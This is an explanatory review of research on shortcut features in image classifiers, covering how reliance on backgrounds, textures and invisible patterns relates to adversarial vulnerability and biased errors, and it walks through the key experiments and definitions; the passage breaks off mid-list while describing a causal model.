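# Shortcut Features, Adversarial Vulnerability and Bias in Image Classifiers

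## The claim and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "dog" or "insect". Developers build modern classifiers by training neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable parameters, on large collections of pictures that people have labelled. The resulting models are often very accurate on new pictures of the same sort, but they fail in two well-known ways. An attacker can often fool a classifier by changing a picture so slightly that no person would notice. A classifier that is very accurate overall can also have far higher error rates on particular groups of images or people. Many researchers trace both failures to *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training pictures but are not part of the intended task. If they are right, removing the shortcuts should make a classifier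 harder to fool and less biased.

### A classifier that uses the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50, a widely used neural network design, to sort photographs into nine broad classes, seven of them animals. The network classified 96.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly. The researchers then removed the object from each photograph and filled the hole with tiles of the surrounding scenery. The network still named the right class 43.6% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

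They also kept the object and replaced the background. Accuracy was 89.9% when the new background came from another picture of the same class, and 75.6% when it came from a class picked at random. Cutting and pasting leaves visual traces that can cause errors, but both sets of pictures contain them, so the 14.3-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much accuracy the network loses when the background no longer indicates the class.

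An attacker might exploit this reliance on backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. Backgrounds from insect photographs were enough to make it label about two thirds of the non-insect objects as insects.

The same habit should produce errors on pictures where animals stand in unusual places. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial tagging service that recognised a cow on an alpine pasture but listed only things like "water" and "beach" for a cow by the sea. The researchers also trained a classifier on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. It misnamed 19% of animals at the camera sites it had trained on and 41% at new sites. Backgrounds probably don't explain all of that rise, since lighting also changes from site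 to site, and error still more than doubled at new sites when the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal.

Anyone can see that the lawn behind a dog has been replaced with the leaf from behind a beetle, but the adversarial attacks that worry security researchers are nearly invisible. A network's dependence on backgrounds may therefore have little to do with its vulnerability to tiny changes in brightness.

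### From pixels to an answer

To a computer, a photograph is a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function f that takes this list, x, and returns one score for each class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score.

Training adjusts the parameters of f, written θ, to reduce a *loss*, a number that is large when the scores favour a wrong class and small when they favour the correct label y. The standard procedure, called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the θ that gives the smallest average loss over the n training pictures:

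(1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A *feature* is any property of the input that f can use to predict the label, such as an outline, a patch of colour or a faint ripple in brightness. A *core feature* is part of what the label means, such as the bird itself when the task is to name the bird. Nothing in the formula separates core features from shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds. The model receives pictures and labels but no account of what makes a bird a waterbird. If most of the waterbirds in the training pictures are on water, then detecting water reduces the average loss, and water may well be easier to learn than beaks and feet. The link between water and the label is a *spurious correlation*, which holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

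A model can score highly on a test set and still rely on a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location and ignored shape. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data contains the same shortcuts, so a model that relies on the shortcut gets the same score as one that relies on shape.

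Real datasets usually contain some exceptions, but an average gives them little weight. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) assembled Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so a model could misclassify all 56 and still be right on 98.8% of the training set. Their conventionally trained network had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy was 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports almost the same figures, 97.3% and 62.6%.

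### Attacks and budgets

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that the model misclassifies it. Researchers set an *attack budget*, the largest change an attacker may make. The usual measures of this change are three norms, written ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, which are different ways of turning many pixel changes into one number (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026, *Attack logics, not outputs*).

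A two-pixel picture shows the difference between norms. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a toy classifier subtracts the right pixel's brightness from the left's, answering "A" if the result is positive and "B" if it is negative. If the left pixel is 0.52 and the right is 0.48, the result is 0.04 and the answer is "A". To get "B", an attacker would darken the left pixel and brighten the right one. Whether a budget of 0.03 is enough depends on the norm used to measure the change.

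| Norm | How it measures a change | Best attack within 0.03 | New result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Sum of the sizes of all pixel changes | Darken the left pixel by 0.03 | 0.01 | A |
| ℓ2 | Straight-line distance (square root of the sum of squares) | Change each pixel by about 0.021 | −0.002 | B |
| ℓ∞ | Size of the largest single pixel change | Change each pixel by 0.03 | −0.02 | B |

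*Adversarial robustness* is accuracy on inputs attacked within a stated budget. The budget must specify the norm because, as the table shows, the toy classifier withstands a change of 0.03 in ℓ1 but fails against a change of 0.03 in either of the other two norms.

Larger images are easier to attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n pixel values, the weights have average size m, and the attacker may change each value by up to ε, the total can shift by up to ε × m × n. If ε is 0.01 of the brightness scale and m is 0.01, the largest possible shift is 0.0002 for two pixel values and about 15 for an image with 150,528.

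The attacker still has to know which way to change each pixel. A *gradient-based attack* uses the model itself to calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) favoured a stronger version, projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and brings the picture back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

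*Adversarial training* is the main defence. As the model learns, developers repeatedly alter the training images to fool it, and train it to classify the altered versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues describe an inner step that finds the permitted change to each image that maximises the loss, and an outer step that adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to minimise the average of this worst-case loss.

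### Three measures of bias

*Machine bias* here means systematically worse errors for some groups or classes than for others. A group combines a label with a shortcut value, so waterbirds on land are one group and waterbirds on water another. Researchers measure bias in at least three ways:

- The *gap between groups* is the difference in accuracy between two groups, usually the best and the worst.
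- *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.
- *Uneven accuracy across classes* compares one label with another and ignores the shortcut value.

The accuracy gap between groups and the worst-group accuracy can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested CLIP, a type of model that learns from pictures paired with text, on animals against common and less common backgrounds. One version recognised 87.76% of vultures against the sky and 41.84% in trees. For dung beetles, the figures were 56.92% on earth and 17.02% on a human hand. The gap is larger for vultures, at about 46 points against 40, but the worst-group accuracy is much lower for dung beetles.

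These gaps may overstate the effect of backgrounds. Wang and colleagues selected the backgrounds based on where this same model did well and badly, which tends to exaggerate the difference. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that backgrounds alone cannot explain the gaps in this dataset.

The accuracy gap between two groups can also close because the classifier gets worse on one of them. If accuracy falls from 95% to 60% on the better group and stays at 60% on the worse one, the gap disappears, but worst-group accuracy stays at 60%, correctly showing no improvement.

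Accuracy by class can miss a shortcut. Suppose each of two classes has 90 test pictures with the usual background, all classified correctly, and 10 with an unusual background, half of them classified wrongly. Both classes score 95%, so comparing them reveals no bias, even though accuracy is 50 points lower on pictures with unusual backgrounds. Class accuracy can also differ without a shortcut, because some classes are harder to tell apart than others. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) lists this among the explanations for uneven class accuracy after adversarial training. A study that reports only class accuracy therefore provides little evidence about shortcuts.

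### The argument in four premises

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, give a clear version of the combined claim. They trace adversarial examples and bias, among other failures, to shortcut learning, and argue that a common cause is an opportunity to find a common solution. The reasoning needs four premises:

1. Classifiers rely on non-semantic shortcuts.
2. Attacks succeed by altering those shortcuts.
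3. Biased errors come from relying on them.
4. The same shortcuts do both, so removing them improves both robustness and bias.

The first premise looks the safest. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites studies in which models relied on backgrounds, texture, and even individual pixels. The word "non-semantic" is a problem, though, because it covers both predictive patterns that people do not perceive and those they see but do not use to recognise the object, such as grass behind a cow. *Benign Adversarial Attack* (Sang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses the term only for patterns that people cannot perceive. Evidence about one kind of pattern may not apply to the other.

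The second premise draws mainly on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which attributes vulnerability to models' sensitivity to features that generalise well. Many of these features are *non-robust*, meaning that a small permitted change to the input can reverse their link with the label. Sang and colleagues similarly hold that an attack corrupts non-semantic features but leaves what a person sees intact. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) goes further and equates the failure to separate robust from non-robust features with shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues more cautiously call adversarial examples "at least partly" a consequence of shortcuts.

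They also qualify the third premise, linking "some—but not all" problems of unfair algorithmic decisions to shortcut learning. Other biased errors may have different causes, and removing a shortcut would not fix them.

The fourth premise would make the claim useful in practice, but it does not follow from the other three. Attacks might exploit faint ripples in brightness while group errors come from backgrounds such as lakes and lawns. A developer could then remove a classifier's reliance on those backgrounds without changing its reliance on the ripples. The main experiments by Dolatabadi and colleagues do not settle this. One was on hidden perturbations in training data and the other was on gender bias in face photographs, and they used separate sets of networks, so neither could show a single shortcut causing both an adversarial weakness and a biased error.

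Attempts to reduce adversarial vulnerability and bias together have had mixed results. Dankworth and colleagues attacked rules about visible concepts, such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign", and retrained models on the resulting examples. This kept the robustness gains of ordinary adversarial training and reduced bias more. But *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* collects studies in which a remedy for one problem worsened the other. Some fairness methods left training examples closer to the point where the model's answer changes, which made them easier to attack. Adversarial training also widened the differences in accuracy between classes.

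## What makes a feature a non-semantic shortcut

The first premise of the argument is that classifiers rely on non-semantic shortcuts. Researchers call the features that cause trouble shortcuts, spurious features, non-robust features or non-semantic features. They often use these terms interchangeably, but a feature can meet the definition of one and not another.

### Four definitions

Geirhos and colleagues define a *shortcut* as a rule that gives the right answer on the training pictures and on new pictures from the same source, but fails on pictures that differ from them systematically. The intended solution works on all three. In their example of stars and moons, a network could have used the shapes' location, but it could also have counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. A test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it, so moving the shapes would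 not have exposed pixel counting, but changing their size would have.

The word *spurious* comes from statistics, where it describes a correlation between two things that do not cause one another. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight, which are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon, although neither affects the other. This correlation is spurious but stable, so moonlight would predict the tides fairly well.

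Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word this way. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on causation. Far more papers objected to a correlation because it fails on new data (126), because it is irrelevant to the task (104), because it could cause harm (80) or because a person would not use it (53). Some papers gave more than one reason.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a correlation in the data spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. The correlation leads to a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on it. Another survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, this would exclude the worst cases, such as a dataset in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. The background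 would then predict the label perfectly, even though it is irrelevant to the task.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a *non-robust feature* by whether a permitted change to the image can reverse the feature's link with the label. The definition does not refer to people or the intended task, but it does depend on the attack budget, so a feature can be robust against a small budget and non-robust against a larger one.

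Sang and colleagues define a *non-semantic feature* as information that people cannot perceive but that generalises to new data and is "intrinsic to solve the target task". They compare classifiers to birds and fish that see ultraviolet light. Their examples are non-robust features and fine detail, such as rapid changes in brightness from one pixel to the next. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether this information is a real property of the task or an accumulation of noise.

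If Sang and colleagues are right, a non-semantic feature need not be a shortcut, because it helps with the intended task and still helps on new images. The phrase "non-semantic shortcut" then makes sense only if "non-semantic" means something other than what they mean by it.

### Invisible or irrelevant

"Non-semantic" can also describe features that people can see but that aren't part of the label's meaning, such as the lake behind a duck or a photographer's signature in the corner. Features that people can see may or may not belong to the task, and the same is true of features they can't see.

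| | Part of the task | Not part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| People can see it | A duck's webbed feet | The lake, or a photographer's signature |
| People cannot see it | Non-semantic features as Sang and colleagues define them | Faint traces of the camera that took the picture |

The difference affects what happens when a feature is removed to improve a classifier. If the classifier stops using the lake, it should do better on ducks in car parks. Removing an invisible but reliable feature may make the classifier harder to attack, but it also discards useful information, and there is no obvious reason it would make the classifier treat groups more equally.

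The line between visible and invisible is also less sharp than it appears in the table. Sang and colleagues had 77 people and a text-recognition program read distorted letters. Adversarial changes misled the program but hardly affected the people. Random noise sharply reduced people's accuracy, while the program's stayed fairly stable. The researchers suggest that the program was using information that people could not. But its training letters also contained random noise, so it may have learned to cope with it.

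*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that adversarial changes contain features people could recognise, but that noise hides these features and each change shows only part of one. If so, some "imperceptible" features are faint, incomplete versions of features people already use.

### Texture, a metal token and gender

Texture is hard to classify as a shortcut because it is partly a core feature. Fur, for example, is part of what makes an animal a cat. Geirhos and colleagues use a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, which standard networks label as an elephant. They criticize the networks for treating texture as the whole definition of the object and ignoring shape. On this view, texture is not spurious, but the networks give it too much weight.

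The complaint is also based on how people see, a less solid standard than it may appear. Bell and Wang point out that most research on human psychology recruited participants from Western, industrialised and wealthy societies, and that some findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere. Matching human vision is also not always the goal. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a medical classifier might be more useful if it noticed things that doctors miss.

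A metal token on a chest X-ray is a clearer case. Bell and Wang recount a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of networks trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from three American hospitals. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the image, in a position that varies by hospital. The networks learned to detect the token. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the token's position indicated the hospital and allowed a reasonable guess at the diagnosis.

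The token is visible and has nothing to do with lungs, but whether it "generalises" depends on where doctors use the network. It would still predict pneumonia at the same hospitals if their rates of the disease stayed the same, and would fail at a new hospital. A researcher who objects only to features that fail on new data would have no objection to the token at the original hospitals, even though the network would still not be using the patient's lungs to make its prediction.

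Gender is a common example of a shortcut in research on face photographs. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which far more women than men are blond. A network can improve its guesses by recognising women. Gender is a shortcut here because it is irrelevant to the task of recognising hair colour, but it would be odd to call it non-semantic, because people notice it immediately and attach much meaning to it. If the task were to recognise gender, hair colour would be the shortcut.

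Whether a feature counts as non-semantic also depends on which labels are available. Bell and Wang describe a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, that shows a person proudly holding up a fish. The label is "tench", the name of the fish. ImageNet has no label for "angler", so the person counts as irrelevant, although most people would say the picture is about the person.

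### Camera traces in vision encoders

Photographs also contain traces of how someone took and processed them. JPEG compression, for example, shrinks files by discarding fine detail, and the damage is often too slight to notice. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated whether vision encoders use such traces as shortcuts. A vision encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use.

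They first measured how strongly compression settings are associated with labels in two versions of ImageNet, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.047 for the smaller version (about 1,000 classes) and 0.067 for the larger one (about 21,000). Both associations are weak, but encoders trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

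The researchers then created an association between compression and class. They chose 22 compression settings and gave each ImageNet class one at random. When they recompressed a training picture, they used its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset.

The network's output contained almost no information about compression at p = 0, and more as p rose. When the association was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures and rose on test pictures with the same planted association, which fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut. The output also came to contain more information about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not tied to the classes, so the network had apparently become sensitive to low-level traces in general.

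Another experiment varied the strength of existing associations between camera settings and the subjects of captioned web pictures. The researchers assembled three sets of 6.4 million pictures with associations of 0.166, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.396. Camera differences interfered most with content recognition in the network trained on the strongest association. The network trained on the weakest association recognised content best.

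These experiments are good evidence that networks learn invisible shortcuts when the data contain them, but the effect is small in ordinary training. A simple classifier applied to a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet predicted an image's compression setting from six options with 37.3% accuracy, compared with about 17% for random guessing. It predicted the camera's manufacturer from nine options with 23.8% accuracy, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

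To see whether this affected recognition, the researchers labelled each test picture based on the most similar training pictures. Only training pictures of the correct class shared the test picture's compression setting in one condition, and only pictures of the wrong classes shared it in the other. Accuracy differed by just 2.7 percentage points between the two conditions, even though the test was designed to bring the effect out.

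Blurring pictures, changing their colours and converting them to greyscale during training reduced sensitivity to the traces. These changes also raised accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues see this as a benefit of ignoring the traces, but training on greyscale pictures also teaches a network to recognise things without colour, which would help with sketches regardless of the traces.

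Camera traces can also be useful. The networks with the strongest planted association were better at telling computer-generated pictures from real photographs. For that task, low-level traces are part of the evidence rather than a shortcut.

### Why networks take shortcuts

A dataset with a shortcut usually has core features too, and these often predict the label better. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the preference for shortcuts to a "principle of least effort", but the effort needed to learn a feature depends on the network and how it is trained. The network that learned the location of stars and moons connected every pixel to every unit in its first layer. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned that shortcut. Training with the usual loss function also does little to make a network learn more features once it has one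 that works.

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted shortcuts in images and found that classifiers differed in how much they relied on them. Convolutional networks partly resisted the shortcuts if they learned in small steps. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them, almost entirely ignored the real content when they had no information about where each patch came from.

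*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* separates a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. To vary the two independently, the researchers made artificial data in which each example had two hidden values, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core value matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut value matched it at most 90% of the time. The researchers multiplied each value by a chosen amount and spread both across a list of 100 numbers, which was the network's only input.

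The multiplier controls availability by setting the feature's *scale*, meaning how much its value differs between the classes. The researchers compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data, since some use of a predictive shortcut is reasonable. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. With a large enough difference in scale, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, as when it was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core feature. Deeper networks showed a larger bias.

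The bias depends on nonlinearity. A network that only multiplies by weights and adds is linear, no matter how many layers it has. Most networks therefore apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Linear networks showed little bias in these experiments, but a single hidden layer with ReLU or Tanh, another common nonlinear function, was enough to create a bias.

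The paper also derives this result mathematically for very wide networks with two layers. Suppose feature 1 has scale a₁ and a predictivity that increases with μ₁, and feature 2 has a₂ and μ₂. A linear network is equally sensitive to changes in the scale of either feature. In a ReLU network, the difference between the two sensitivities has the same sign as:

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

The network therefore relies more on the feature with the larger product of scale and μ. If the two features are equally predictive, it always relies more on the one with the larger scale. It can also rely more on the less predictive feature if that feature's scale is large enough. The derivation assumes that the data contain very little noise and uses a simpler approximation of the ReLU network's behaviour. It gives the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its size.

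Pictures gave similar results. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The network favoured whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably. This may help explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does. On the Waterbirds photographs, shrinking the background, removing patches of it and removing its colour each made networks better at recognising birds in unusual places.

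A preference for large-scale features is somewhat at odds with the claim that shortcuts make classifiers easy to attack. An attacker has to make a bigger change to reverse a larger-scale feature, so if scale alone determined which shortcuts networks favored, they would tend to favor ones that resist small attacks.

Availability also depends on more than scale. The same researchers passed features through random nonlinear layers, which made them harder to extract but no less predictive. Networks became more biased towards the shortcut when the core feature was harder to extract in this way. A network could therefore still rely on a tiny feature if it were simple enough.

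### A proof that the simpler feature comes first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that simplicity can have this effect. Each example in their model is a list of d values, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as "exclusive or" (XOR). Neither value alone predicts the label. The third value, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, so a network can do well by copying it. The remaining values are random.

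The network has two layers with ReLU and starts with small, random weights. It learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples. At first, the weights for the shortcut and for the XOR rule both grow at a compounding rate, but the shortcut starts with an advantage because a single value already correlates with the label. This advantage increases with the square root of d, and the network soon copies the third value.

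The network now classifies most examples correctly, so they produce little loss and barely change its weights. The XOR signal almost stops growing. As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions, even though the network had enough examples to learn XOR if the shortcut had not been there.

The proof requires fresh examples at every step, large batches and a sufficiently wide network. It also requires the share of exceptions, λ, to shrink faster than 1/log d, so that it approaches zero as the examples get longer. This last assumption matters most for real datasets, where the share of exceptions is fixed.

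When exceptions to the shortcut make up a fixed share of the training data, the network can still learn the XOR rule. It gets the exceptions badly wrong, and the resulting loss eventually reduces the shortcut's weights, which lets the XOR signal grow. In simulations with d = 100 and enough exceptions, several of the network's ten hidden units learned the XOR rule, while others kept responding to the shortcut.

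LaBonte and Muthukumar also worked out an idealised version with a single hidden unit, in which the XOR signal eventually overtakes the shortcut. Until then it grows at a rate of:

2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.40 when one example in ten is an exception and about 0.09 when one in a hundred is. The network can still learn the real rule from rare exceptions, but it would need several times as much training. The researchers have not proved that a full network behaves the same way.

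### Patterns too faint to see

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, showed that networks will learn an invisible pattern in preference to the content of a picture. The attacks in the title are a way of making pictures useless as training data. Someone who does not want a company to train face recognition on their photographs can add faint changes to them before posting them online. ("Availability" here refers to whether the data are usable, not to how easily a network extracts a feature.)

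Researchers had already found several ways to calculate such changes, most of them slow. Yu and colleagues found that a linear classifier could sort the changes from these methods by label, without the pictures, with an accuracy of between 91.5% and 100%. The same kind of classifier was only 49.9% accurate on the pictures themselves.

They then made their own patterns without looking at any pictures. They gave each class its own region in an abstract space, drew random points from that region and turned each point into a mosaic of small square patches. Every picture received a different mosaic, but mosaics for the same class were similar. The mosaics typically changed each brightness value by 6 steps out of 255, or about 2.4% of the range.

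The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered ones. They used four datasets: SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small pictures), and 100 classes from ImageNet.

| Dataset | Accuracy after training on ordinary pictures | Accuracy after training on altered pictures | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.2% | 8.0% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 13.5% | 10% |
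| CIFAR-100 | 74.8% | 9.0% | 1% |
| ImageNet (100 classes) | 79.7% | 11.0% | 1% |

People could still see all the content, but the networks learned very little of it. They did learn some, since accuracy on the last two datasets is well above chance. Changing only some of the classes mainly affected those classes. When the researchers altered the training pictures of a single CIFAR-10 class, accuracy was 2.7% on that class and averaged 94.7% on the other nine.

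The patterns had a very small scale but were extremely simple, which fits the idea that simplicity can make up for size. But simplicity was not enough, because the patterns also had to survive the random shifts and flips that developers commonly use to add variety to training pictures. When Yu and colleagues left out the square patches and gave each pixel its own value, the patterns did not survive, and the networks learned the content of the pictures instead.

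Exceptions made a large difference here, as they did in the simulations of the XOR model, where enough of them allowed the network to learn the real rule. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures had the patterns and 20% did not, accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 86.5% after training on the unaltered 20% alone. The network learned almost nothing useful from the altered pictures, but they did not stop it from learning from the others.

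Ordinary datasets are unlikely to contain a pattern that is in every picture and separates the classes this cleanly. The compression settings in ImageNet, with an association of 0.047, are a more realistic example, and their effect on recognition was slight. Yu and colleagues also altered only the training pictures, whereas an adversarial attack alters only the test pictures. Their experiment shows that a network can learn to depend on a pattern nobody can see, but it does not show that attackers succeed against ordinary classifiers by changing such patterns.

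## Do attacks work through features that people cannot see?

The argument's second premise is that attacks succeed by altering non-semantic shortcuts. Most of its support comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, an MIT paper that formally defines non-robust features and reports two experiments that tested whether real datasets contain them.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

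The definitions cover a task with two classes, where the label y is 1 or −1. A feature f turns each picture x into a number, and these numbers are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. E stands for an average over the dataset, and δ for any change within the attack budget.

- A feature is *useful* if E[y × f(x)] is at least some positive number ρ, meaning that it correlates with the label.
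- A useful feature is *robust* if E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] is at least some positive number γ, meaning that it still correlates with the label after the worst permitted change to each picture.
- A useful feature is *non-robust* if that worst-case average is negative, meaning that an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

Suppose a feature measures how strongly a pattern appears in a picture, and this strength has standard deviation s across the dataset. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can change the strength by ε, which changes the feature by ε/s once it is rescaled to unit variance. For example, suppose the feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the label and the budget is 0.5. If s is 5, the attack lowers the correlation by 0.1, to 0.5, so the feature is robust. If s is 0.5, the attack lowers it by 1, to −0.4, so the feature is non-robust.

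The two patterns predict the label equally well and differ only in scale.

### A training set without non-robust features

If non-robust features cause vulnerability, then removing them from the training pictures should produce a robust classifier without adversarial training. The MIT researchers had no list of non-robust features to remove, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10.

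For each training picture, they took another picture at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer gave nearly the same numbers as for the original. They gave the result the original's label. The features that the robust network used therefore still matched the label, while everything else came from the random picture and was unrelated to the label. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way using an ordinary network.

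They then trained new networks on these datasets in the ordinary way and tested them on normal CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Attacked, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Attacked, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
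| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. The network's design and training procedure stayed the same, so they cannot be the only causes of vulnerability. The researchers got the same results with a different network design, which rules out the possibility that the new network directly copied the robust one's parameters.

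Training on the rebuilt pictures still gave much less protection than adversarial training did. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of dataset with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). Accuracy was 18.93% within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original figure, but only 12.37% within an ℓ∞ budget of 4 brightness steps out of 255. They conclude that filtering the data is not enough and that some of the weakness lies in the model.

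### A training set whose labels match only the perturbation

The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are useful on their own. The MIT researchers took each training picture, chose a wrong class for it, and changed the picture slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class. They then relabeled the picture as that class. For CIFAR-10, they limited each change to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, equivalent to changing each of a picture's 3,072 brightness values by about 0.9% of the range. To a person, the new dataset looks like the old one with all the labels wrong.

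They chose the wrong classes in two ways. In the *random* version, each picture got a class at random. In the *shifted* version, each class got the label of the next class on the list, so all the birds became "cats". They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on normal pictures with correct labels. They also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

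| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random wrong labels, matching perturbations | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted wrong labels, matching perturbations | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted version gives the stronger evidence. A network that learned from visible content would call birds "cats" and so get normal birds wrong. Only the perturbations matched the pictures' labels, so the 43.7% accuracy must come largely from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in normal pictures of the class they were labeled as.

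A control experiment supports this. When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to calculate the perturbations, the new network's accuracy on correct labels fell to 5.8%. It gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time, so it had mostly learned the visible content. With perturbations from an ordinary network, it gave the shifted label only 16.2% of the time.

The result from the random version has another possible explanation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy on data of this kind. A perturbation can make a visible feature very slightly stronger, and because random labels have no other link with visible features, a network can learn from even this slight change. The MIT researchers replied in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*, that they had designed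 the shifted version to deal with this problem. In that version, visible features point strongly to the wrong label, and a slight change cannot reverse this.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn to classify correctly from pictures that are all mislabelled, even when nobody has altered the pictures. It described the MIT experiment as a special case of learning from a model's errors, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the two are related. In Wallace's experiment, the wrong labels carry information about the pictures because a model chose them. If that model labels a horse on grass as a frog, a new model can learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true. In the shifted version of the MIT experiment, however, the label depends only on the picture's original class, so the useful information has to be in the perturbation.

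The experiment may also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. The MIT researchers trained five network designs on shifted-label pictures made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks on the ResNet-50, as one would expect if they used the same non-robust features as that network.

### The causal version of the premise

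The MIT researchers call non-robust features useful, not spurious. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, make the stronger claim that adversarial vulnerability comes from models' focus on spurious correlations. They start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects:

- Content (C) and style (S) both cause the picture (X). Content is whatever matters for the task, and style is everything else.
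- Content alone causes the label (Y).
- The picture, the label and the network's parameters (θ) together determine the attacker's perturbation (E).
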